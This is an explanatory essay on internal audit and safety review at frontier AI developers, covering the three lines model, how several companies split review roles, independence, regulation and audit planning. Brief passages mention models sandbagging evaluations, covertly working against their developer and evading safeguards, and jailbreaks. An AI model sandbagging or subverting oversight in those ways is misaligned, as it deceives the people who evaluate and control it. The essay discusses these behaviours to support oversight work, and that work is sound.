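# Internal audit and safety review at AI developers

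## The three lines: who builds, who checks and who audits

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. In safety review and internal audit, people other than the model's builders test that decision. The methods come mostly from banking, accounting and safety engineering, where companies have long employed some staff to check the work of others. AI developers have so far adopted only parts of these methods.

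### One release, from the tests to the board

Claude Opus 5, a large language model from Anthropic, is a convenient example. Its *System Card* (2026), a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards, is dated July 24. The rules for deciding whether to release the model were in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8.

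Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic ran a set of evaluations on it, some of them for the scaling policy, which covers dangers such as sabotage by the model and help with chemical and biological weapons. In the system card, the company then argued largely by comparing Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, the strongest model it offered for general use. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend), and it said Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. This approach saves work, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment carries over to Opus 5.

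Under the policy, a designated staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer uses the company's risk assessments to decide whether to approve deployments. Such an approval works as a release gate, a point in development that a model may not pass without a recorded approval.

In a separate document called a risk report, a developer periodically gives a fuller account of the overall risk of its models and safeguards. Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February 2026, according to its log of policy versions (2026), and publishes one every three to six months rather than with each release. Subject-matter experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the draft and the comments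 and give final approval. They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect and remove some of the board's members.

The board normally hears about a risk decision after management has made it. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The policy requires a separate risk analysis at launch only when a model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, so the first risk report to cover a model like Opus 5 may reach the board months after customers have started using it. The policy doesn't stop management from telling the board sooner.

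A gate at public launch also does not cover internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, often before or without public release. Anthropic includes internally deployed models in its risk reports when they could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, through misalignment or by automating research. One worry behind the rule is that a model used throughout an AI company could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence staff use to judge whether models are safe.

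The policy prescribes all of this. An auditor would check whether staff did these things in July 2026, in this order and with the right papers in front of them.

### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, divides these responsibilities into three "lines". The first line delivers the product. At an AI developer, it consists of the teams that build, test and run a model and are responsible for the risks of doing so. For Opus 5, these are the researchers who trained and evaluated it and the engineers who operate its safeguards. The second line consists of staff outside those teams who set risk standards and check and challenge the first line's work. Colleagues who look for flaws in a draft risk report are doing second-line work. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management,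 tests the first two lines and reports to the board.

The path that Opus 5 followed has no obvious third-line step. The closest equivalents in Anthropic's policy are a regular internal review of how the company implements the policy and a roughly annual check by an outside party. The outside party checks only whether the company followed the main procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

All three lines deal with controls, which are measures meant to reduce a risk. Examples include a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons, a restriction on who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a required sign-off. The first line operates most controls, the second line sets the standard they should meet, and internal auditors find out whether the controls exist and work.

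The Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to place, because the officer both oversees how teams carry out the policy and approves their releases. The IIA defines its lines as roles, so one person can hold both a first-line and a second-line role. But second-line work remains part of management, and the IIA says it is "never fully independent from management", even when the person doing it reports straight to the board. *The Three Lines Model*, a companion paper from the IIA, describes second-line staff who also set limits and policy as "in the kitchen making sausages". An officer who approves releases, however capably, cannot give the board an independent opinion on those approvals.

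The IIA sets stricter terms for the third line. Internal auditors answer to the board, have unrestricted access to the people, resources and data they need, and plan and carry out their work without interference. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive. It also approves the audit plan and its budget, and meets the executive without management present. Auditors do not vouch for any activity they run or recently ran. If the board wants an opinion on such an activity, it has to bring in a qualified outsider.

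A board needs internal audit to check the information it gets from executives. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a principal–agent problem in which directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but most of them work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive tells it how far it can trust that estimate, for instance by reporting that the method behind a low figure is flawed.

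### Where the model came from

Nobody is sure who invented the three lines model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, reports theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control, and finds the first explicit mentions in 2003, in a paper by Roman Kräussl and a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority. Widespread failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which made the model popular with regulators. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it.

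The older version was called the "three lines of defence". The IIA adopted it in 2013, began a review in January 2019 and announced in July 2020 that it had dropped "of defence" from the name (IIA, 2020). It said that "defence" made risk management sound like only stopping bad things from happening, while "lines" suggested silos, or a sequence in which work passes from one line to the next. The revised model has six written principles, describes roles that people perform at the same time, and gives the board a larger role, with information moving in both directions between the board, management and the auditors. The IIA kept the numbering because people knew it. The Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a guide for auditors in the UK and Ireland, calls the changes "not radical", which seems right. The most useful change for someone setting up a safety review is that they may blend the first two lines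 while keeping the third separate.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and its popularity is not evidence that it does. Some studies of internal audit on its own are mildly encouraging. In one survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit, but the sample is small and the perceived decline may not be real. Critics of the model in banking have argued that second-line staff are too close to the people making the profits, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not notice that they see only what the first line shows them. Another complaint is that when several people are in charge of a risk, each can assume that somebody else is managing it.

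### Evaluation, review and audit

People at AI companies use these words loosely, and a good deal of confusion follows.

An evaluation measures the model. Testers might ask it a few hundred questions about handling pathogens and count the correct answers, or record how often it deceives a simulated user. A review judges one model or one decision. The reviewer reads the evaluation results and the description of the safeguards and concludes that the release should go ahead, wait or stop. Sometimes the reviewer works from a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

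An audit tests the process and its controls. The auditor asks whether the team ran every test the policy requires, whether it ran them on the version that shipped, and whether the person who signed off had seen the results. A model can do well in its evaluations and pass its review even when the process behind both is flawed.

For example, in October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its own first year under the policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Both were lapses in process, but the second also made the results less reliable, because a test without those techniques can make a model look less dangerous than it is. An auditor would record each lapse as a finding, which is a conclusion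 that a control is missing, weak or not working as described. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right, but it was assessing its own process.

Auditors and reviewers mostly start from first-line documentation: the evaluation reports, safeguard descriptions, logs and risk assessments that the team under review has written or selected. They have two main ways to check it. One is reperformance, in which the reviewer repeats a test or procedure instead of reading the team's account of it. The other is a completeness test, which compares a list of systems, models or traffic with an independent source to see whether anything is missing. For example, an auditor might compare a team's list of internally deployed models with the records of the computers that run them.

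The board ultimately receives assurance, an evidence-backed statement that risks are being managed as claimed, made for someone who must rely on it. The IIA's definition adds that whatever is under review must be compared with established criteria. This matters more at an AI developer than at a bank because the developer's criteria are often vague. An auditor can confirm that a team met a written standard, but there is little to confirm if the standard requires only "adequate" safeguards.

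### An audit procedure for AI systems

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, made an early attempt to define a procedure for auditing AI products. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Their framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with an invented client who wants photo booths that take a picture when somebody smiles.

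In scoping, the product team hands over its requirements, and the auditors write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's likely social impact. In mapping, the auditors use interviews and old design records to establish who built what. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering exercise that lists the ways a design could fail so that they can decide which to test first. During artifact collection, they work through a checklist of the documents that should exist. The most important are a model card, which describes a model's performance and intended uses, and a datasheet, which describes how the training data were collected. The smile detector's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people pictured were 45 or younger.

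In the testing stage, the auditors work with the system directly. They feed it images chosen to make it fail and rank each failure by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and draw up a repair plan with the engineers. The photo booth can go ahead once it has more varied training data and an opt-in screen. A second invented client wants software to screen families for child abuse, where a missed case can lead to a child's death and a false alarm can break up a family. That audit may end with the company stalling or cancelling the project.

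The order of work carries over well to large language models, as does recording which documents the auditors wrote and which came from the product team. Other parts carry over less well. The procedure starts from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, a difficulty that Raji and colleagues raise. They also let auditors write missing documentation, which those auditors could not afterwards vouch for under the IIA's rule on recent responsibility.

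The term "internal audit" also has two meanings here. Raji and colleagues call an audit internal because employees carry it out, and those employees present the findings to the leadership and the product team. Schuett uses the term in its corporate sense, for a permanent function that stands outside management and reports to the board. A company can have its employees carry out many audits without having a function of this kind.

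### Why evaluations and outside testers leave a gap

Schuett's two papers apply the corporate sense to AI developers. The earlier one assigns the roles at a medium-sized laboratory. A project's lead researcher would own its risks, and risk, legal and compliance staff would form the second line, though lawyers who make decisions belong in the first. Schuett expects the arrangement to expose risks that two teams each believe the other is handling, catch practices that look good on paper but fail in use, and give the board a source of information other than the executives. Schuett admits that these expectations are based on plausibility.

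The later paper deals with the third line alone, and with an obvious objection. Developers already run evaluations and pay outsiders to run more, so what would auditors add? Schuett's answer starts from the ways in which a developer's own evaluations can mislead it:

- The developer may never test for a particular capability. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask what other companies run.
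- Results from a laboratory may say little about behaviour in the world. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones and see how well they do.
- The people who evaluate a model during training are often the people building it, who want to ship it and may play down bad results without meaning to. Auditors could sit in on the discussions and dispute the reading.
- Most evaluations record what a model does and not why. A model able to recognise a test could hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and auditors with enough technical skill could test for that directly.

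Outside testers help most with the incentive to play down results. They help less with the other problems because, as Schuett notes of external audits generally, outsiders may lack context, companies hesitate to show them sensitive work, and their findings cover only one point in time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that developers commission evaluations of particular capabilities from specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and obtain security certificates. It found little evidence that anyone checks a developer's governance, its organisational controls or its compliance with its own safety framework. Models in internal use before release were also largely outside the arrangements.

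I think that last gap is the strongest reason for a third line, because companies have the most reason to interpret their most important commitments leniently. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards fall short of a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so, as Schuett points out, everyone involved has an incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors who attend the meetings and read the papers could tell the board whether staff had examined the question or treated it as a formality. They could also take reports from employees who fear retaliation, though Schuett concedes that this is not a typical task for auditors. Developers also face outside pressure in Europe. Gomez and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk,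 and to have the results reported to the board or its equivalent, but doesn't specify who does the work.

### Friction, capture and skill

One of the three limits Schuett names is that internal audit adds friction, since it takes up the time of senior people who may resent it, and a serious finding can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws in the methods and added weeks or months more. Developers do sometimes accept delay. In 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" level for cyberattack capability, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model did reach that level, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections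 at launch. The pace of releases is the harder problem. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit cycle would span about three releases.

Management can also undermine internal audit's independence, because executives have informal ways of influencing people who formally report to the board. Schuett cites research from other industries in which internal auditors teamed up with the managers they were supposed to monitor. Schuett recommends also keeping external auditors and independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), whose careers depend less on those executives.

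The remaining limit is that the benefits depend on individuals. Few people know both auditing and AI, and auditors have traditionally been strongest in finance. Schuett suggests that developers hire auditors and teach them AI, and also teach people who already work on AI governance to audit. Until a team has both kinds of knowledge, it can confirm that an evaluation report exists and carries the right signature, but it will have trouble judging whether the evaluation was good.

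## Assigning the roles and making the checkers independent

To work out who checks whom at an AI developer, it helps to start with five jobs that someone must do whenever a company judges a model, then ask who does each one and what that person could lose by doing it honestly. Job titles are a poor guide because a "head of safety" may run experiments at one company and approve releases at another.

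### Five jobs

The author writes the assessment of a model's risks and safeguards. The challenger looks for flaws in that assessment. The decider approves the model, refuses it or attaches conditions, and is accountable for the outcome. The auditor checks whether all three followed the company's rules and whether those rules are adequate. The board recipient is a director or committee of directors who hears from the challenger, the auditor and the decider, and can act on what they report. Authors belong to the first line, challengers to the second and auditors to the third. The decider is usually the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen.

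Suppose a team reports that its classifier blocks 99% of requests for help with nerve agents. The challenger asks where the test requests came from, learns that the engineers had used the same ones to tune the classifier, and has a chemist write new ones. The figure drops to 91%. The decider sees both numbers and releases the model to vetted customers only. A few weeks later, the auditor checks the file to see whether the decider had the lower number before approving the release, and tries to open an account without being vetted. The board recipient hears about the dispute and how it ended. If nobody does the challenger's job, the file contains only the 99% figure, and the decider, auditor and board recipient all rely on it.

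### Six questions about independence

A reviewer's independence depends mostly on who can reward or punish the reviewer. Someone setting up a review can ask six questions about each role, and can check the answers in contracts, budgets and access logs:

- Who appoints the reviewer, and who can remove them?
- Who decides the reviewer's pay and promotion, and does any of that pay gain value when a model ships on time?
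- Who controls the reviewer's budget, including the computing time it takes to repeat a test?
- Can the reviewer open logs, query the model and question engineers without permission from the team under review?
- What happens if the reviewer objects the day before a launch?
- Did the reviewer build, run or approve the thing under review in the past year? The IIA's own limit for auditors is 12 months.

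Pay is a harder question at an AI developer than at most companies because staff often hold shares. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company expects a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Even if the board fixed an auditor's salary there, most of the auditor's wealth could still be in shares that might lose value if a model were delayed. Paying auditors and senior challengers in cash would deal with this, but it would make them harder to recruit.

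Not every role requires passing all six questions. Authors fail most of them, which is fine as long as they can write down bad results without suffering for it. A decider cannot be independent of the company's commercial interests, but should not also write the assessment or handle complaints about it.

Challengers need the power to delay a release more than anyone else, because their objections lose most of their value once the model is out. They can report to an executive, as long as that executive doesn't run research or product development. Auditors should pass every question except the one about delay, because an auditor who can block a release takes part in a decision they would later have to audit. Auditors can take their concerns to the board instead, so whoever hears them there has to be able to stop a release, meet reviewers without executives in the room, and pay for technical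 advice from someone who doesn't work for the chief executive.

### Anthropic

The challengers, colleagues who comment on a draft, have the least protection of the people who handle Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's published policy has no rule about who they are or whether they may have worked on the model. The authors "may" use their comments to improve the report, but the policy includes no stated power for challengers to delay it.

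Their comments go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with the report, so executives cannot easily leave out the objections. At least 200 employees must also receive the final report without redactions, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were supposed to get the full text. Anthropic restricted access because some information was both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive, and because the company was growing.

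The Responsible Scaling Officer, who both approves releases and oversees the policy, fails the test more plainly. The officer also ensures that the work has enough resources, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and receives reports of violations. An employee who believes an approval violated the policy could therefore end up reporting it to the person who gave the approval and who interprets the policy. Anthropic has partly addressed this without separating approval from oversight. Staff can take a report to another executive, and a complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member.

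Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has tended to come from the top of the technical staff. In October 2024, chief science officer Jared Kaplan took over the role from chief technology officer Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, according to the company's announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. People in such posts understand the models far better than a compliance lawyer would. But they also lead the work they are approving, and a founder has more to gain than most from a successful release. The policy requires only "a designated member of staff", so Anthropic could appoint someone from outside research without rewriting it.

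The trustees of Anthropic's trust hold no equity and are independent of management and investors (Anthropic, 2026). They elect and can remove a majority of the directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Since April 2026 they have also been able to request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief them regularly.

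The value of this independence depends on what the trustees understand and who can overrule them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as letting the founders and employees together override the trust, and thinks the trustees look more like good governance people than AI safety people. A trustee without a technical background has little basis for challenging a report that management wrote and approved, so the trust's most valuable power is probably its ability to call in outside reviewers.

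Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL reported that its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The scaling policy sends risk reports to the full board and assigns this committee no separate task, so it is unclear what the committee does with them.

The strictest independence rules in the policy apply to outside reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individuals who do the review, nor anyone above them in the organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Close personal relationships with Anthropic staff, including shared housing, also rule people out. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. A developer could apply most of these rules to its internal challengers. The timing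 is less helpful, because management has already approved the report by the time reviewers comment on it. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

Anthropic's regular internal review of the policy comes closest to the auditor's job, but the company doesn't say who performs it. A company preparing to sell shares to the public very likely has people auditing its accounts. An outsider would have to ask whether they also look at model safety.

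### OpenAI

OpenAI more clearly separates the job of challenging a release from the job of deciding on it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. It can also ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

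The advisory group has good access to evidence but a weak position. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair to one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who has caused trouble for the leadership needs its goodwill to stay on. The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster", in the framework's phrase.

That last rule is defensible because one identifiable person should answer for a release, and a committee that cannot agree should not be able to block an urgent repair. But a company can keep a single decider and still make the challengers harder to ignore. It could let them impose a hold of a few days, require the decider to give written reasons for lifting it, and send those reasons to the board at once. OpenAI has committed to recording the advisory group's recommendation and reasoning, but its decision-making rules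 do not require anyone to alert the board when the leadership departs from that recommendation.

OpenAI makes up for some of this at board level. Its Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). The committee can demand information from leadership, and the full board can reverse a decision.

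The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the state's agreement with OpenAI on the restructuring, and Delaware negotiated its own terms. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the committee stayed with the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including halting a release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's scaling policy gives no board committee a comparable written power.

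A committee is less independent of a company when its members also sit on the company's board. When OpenAI restructured, its nonprofit and its corporation had the same directors, except that Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the nonprofit's board. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to reach at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who serve only on the nonprofit's board, so it needed one more.

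A committee's power to halt a release is also useful only if the committee hears about the problem in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes risk determinations that "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and that the board committee oversees. An auditor would want to know who decides whether a determination goes to the group, and on what basis. Outsiders have also had trouble following this process. In a September 2026 review of the restructuring commitments, the campaign group Not for Private Gain (2026) set out what OpenAI should include in a forthcoming report so that the public and the attorneys general could better judge its progress.

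The teams and rules under these bodies have been changing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remained. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework after GPT-6 Astra neared the critical threshold for cyberattack capability. In the existing version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a critical level. An auditor could check whether the new rules took effect before any model reached that level.

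### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has given much of this work to councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. One or more of them would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an early-warning threshold for a dangerous capability. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how the company was implementing the framework. Version 3, from September 2025, refers more generally to a governance function that must find the safety case adequate before an external release.

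Like Anthropic's officer, a council that approves response plans and also checks how well the framework is working is partly checking itself. Senior insiders have led the councils. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, as the head of the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, as a co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council. A group is harder to persuade than one officer, but it can be difficult to say afterwards who was responsible for a group's approval. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has internal auditors and a board audit committee, as large listed companies generally do. The framework does not make clear whether either of them examines decisions about model safety.

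xAI, which develops the Grok models, has published less structure. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it said that it intended to assign a "risk owner" to areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. That covers the author's job and perhaps the decider's. The company described no separate group of challengers and no route from reviewers to the board. It may have had both, since companies leave a lot out of public documents. A regulator or customer should put such a role down as undocumented and ask for a name, a reporting line and an example of the person's work.

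### What the law requires

The European Union goes into the most detail. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Commitment 8 of the code requires companies to assign four responsibilities for severe, large-scale risks: overseeing how the company manages the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance about it. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

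The code then describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate. A board committee or another independent body handles oversight. Executives who run research or product development own the risks and assign responsibility for parts of them to the managers below. A different executive, who must not also be responsible for research or products, supports and monitors the work. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance, supported by an audit function or its equivalent. A chief science officer would be hard to fit into the monitoring role on these terms, although a company could give that role to another executive or justify a different arrangement.

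Under the same commitment, companies must give people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy attitude to risk. Signs of this include incentives and independence that let staff assess risks without bias. These requirements cover similar matters to the questions about budget, access and pay, but the code lets each company decide how much is enough. Small firms have lighter requirements. A single board member can handle oversight, and the board can periodically review the company's risk management instead of setting up an audit function.

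California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires less. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how they institute internal governance practices to ensure this happens. The act doesn't require a committee, officer or auditor, but companies must follow their published frameworks or face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company whose framework says that challengers review every major release therefore takes a legal risk if it skips the review.

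This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its published framework for California and the public summary of its EU one, assigns responsibility in a single page. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible in the EU, where its board oversees compliance. OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a release. It isn't clear whether such a cross-reference makes the advisory group's procedures enforceable in California. OpenAI also describes legal and compliance reviews of its risk management and outside audits of its information security, but it doesn't identify an internal auditor for model safety.

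New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so it also requires large developers to publish how they govern themselves but lets them choose the structure. These laws resemble company policies because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, early company frameworks, with commitments such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, became a foundation for the state laws and the EU's rules. A developer that complies with the state laws may therefore have done little more than describe its existing practices accurately. The European arrangement is a better template for a developer starting from nothing.

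### How far apart should reviewers and builders be?

The argument for separating reviewers from builders is about incentives. Builders want to ship their model, and good safeguards cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin reported. A reviewer who shares a manager with the builders will hear about that cost every week, but nobody else will bring up the unlikely disaster the safeguards are meant to prevent.

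The argument against full independence is that outsiders miss things. Someone who has never trained a model may not notice that a test ran on an old version, or that it left out a basic technique for drawing out the model's abilities, as some of Anthropic's tests did in 2024. Independent reviewers also depend on what the team writes down, and builders who see them as police may write down less and mention fewer worries informally. When a fully independent reviewer reads a polished report and finds nothing wrong, the review adds very little, and it may do harm if it makes the board less careful.

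Reviewers should work closer to the development teams if they mostly miss problems, but they need more distance from the people who pay them if they mostly see problems and keep quiet. There is little public evidence about which failure is more common, partly because a reviewer who keeps quiet leaves no record of the problem.

Some developers are now trying to get checkers who are both knowledgeable and independent by bringing in outsiders. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that evaluate or study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can use saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending a team of six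 for four months to study whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this.

These assessors answer to their own organisations and will be close enough to the work to learn a lot. Their main power is to publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. The restriction on conversations is more serious. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief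 executive, promised in September.

Among a company's own staff, physical and technical closeness damages independence much less than shared bosses and rewards. Challengers can sit with the engineers, read the same channels and run the same tools, while an executive outside research decides their pay. Engineers from another project can join the challengers for one review and then go back, which brings in current knowledge and limits the time they have to make allies. Auditors should keep more distance, because part of their job is to notice when challengers have become too comfortable with the engineers.

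### Filling the roles

The arrangement below would suit a developer with several hundred employees or more. The suggested five-day hold is long enough to rerun a disputed test and short enough that people will use it.

| Role | Who fills it | Who appoints them and sets their pay | Power over a release | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The researchers and engineers who tested the model and built its safeguards | Research and product managers | Can refuse to sign an assessment they think is wrong | Must report failed and abandoned tests |
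| Challenger | A standing technical team, with engineers on loan from other projects | An executive who runs neither research nor products | Can hold a release for five working days | No work on the model in the past 12 months |
| Decider | The chief executive or a named deputy | The board | Approves, refuses or attaches conditions, and sends the board written reasons for lifting a hold | Does not write the assessment or handle complaints about it |
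| Auditor | The head of internal audit, with AI specialists on staff | A board committee, which also sets the budget and pays in cash | None, but can go to the committee at any time | Takes no part in release decisions |
| Board recipient | A committee of non-executive directors with its own technical adviser | Shareholders, or a trust or nonprofit parent | Can halt a release | No pay that depends on releases |

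A company with 30 people cannot fill all of these roles separately, so some of them will go to outsiders or part-timers. The author and the challenger should still be different people, even if the challenger is a borrowed colleague. The chief executive should not choose the auditor.

| Role | Who fills it | What makes up for the lack of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The lead researcher on the model | Keeps the raw test results where the challenger can read them |
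| Challenger | A researcher from another project, or a paid specialist if the company has only one project | The chief executive names the challenger before testing starts, and the objections go to the board recipient unedited |
| Decider | The chief executive | Writes a page of reasons for each release, including any objection overruled |
| Auditor | An outside reviewer, once a year and after any serious incident | The board recipient chooses the reviewer and receives the report first |
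| Board recipient | One non-executive director with no other job at the company | Can delay a release until the full board meets, and has a small budget for technical advice |

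## Planning the audits: scope, staffing and access

An internal audit team at an AI developer will probably be small and have far more to examine than it can cover in a year. Most audit functions spend their time where the most risk remains after accounting for the company's controls, rather than auditing each department in turn. The appendices to the paper by Gomez and colleagues adapt this method to AI developers. The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, a July 2025 practice guide, explains the general procedure in more detail.

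### From risks to a list of possible audits

Auditors begin by learning how the company works. They read its strategy, board minutes, safety framework and regulatory filings, then talk to directors, executives and the people who do the work. The IIA recommends informal conversations as well as meetings, because employees may raise concerns informally that they would otherwise keep to themselves.

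The next step is to assess the risks. Many companies have a risk register, a list in which management scores each risk by likelihood and severity. In an invented register from Gomez and colleagues, the theft of model weights by a state scores 15, an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability scores 10, and employees' misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. Three of the five entries have no date of last assessment. An auditor should ask about missing dates, because the score may be an initial guess that nobody has reviewed.

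Managers usually think about residual risk, the risk that remains with controls in place. Auditors also need to estimate inherent risk, the risk without any controls, because a low residual score is accurate only if the controls work. The IIA tells auditors to rely on management's risk register only after they have checked it and concluded that the company manages risk effectively. A new audit team won't have done that, so it should score the risks itself in its first year.

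Auditors then list everything they could examine, which the profession calls the audit universe. One way to build the list is to trace how a risk would turn into harm. For example, before a cyberattack carried out with the company's model, evaluators might underestimate the model's hacking ability, and executives might release it on that basis. An attacker might then get past the misuse classifier, the monitoring team might not notice, and the response team might act too slowly. The auditors list the control that should stop the attack at each of these points. Incident response will come up under several risks, so the board can learn something about all of them from one audit of it.

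Some companies compare the list with personnel records to make sure it includes every team. An AI developer could do the same with its computing bills.

### Three levels of audit

Gomez and colleagues sort the possible audits into three levels: the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance.

A model-level audit tests whether evaluations find what a model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attacks. An auditor might repeat a cyber evaluation with better prompting, or compare cryptographic fingerprints to confirm that the company shipped the version it had tested. These audits cost the most because they need scarce specialists, secure computing and repeated tests, though the outside testing that many developers already pay for reduces the extra cost. They also slow releases the most, since a rerun can delay a launch. The pressure on release schedules may grow. CBS News'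 *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Even an excellent model-level audit can't show whether somebody could steal the weights, and its results go out of date fastest.

System-level audits cover access controls, logging, monitoring, weight security and incident response. An auditor could send forbidden requests from a test account and see whether an alert reaches anyone. The cost is moderate because ordinary IT and security auditors already know how to do most of this work. These audits also rarely delay a release, since most of the systems they cover sit outside the launch process. A system-level audit might show that staff would notice and contain a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed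 or whether the company should have released the model.

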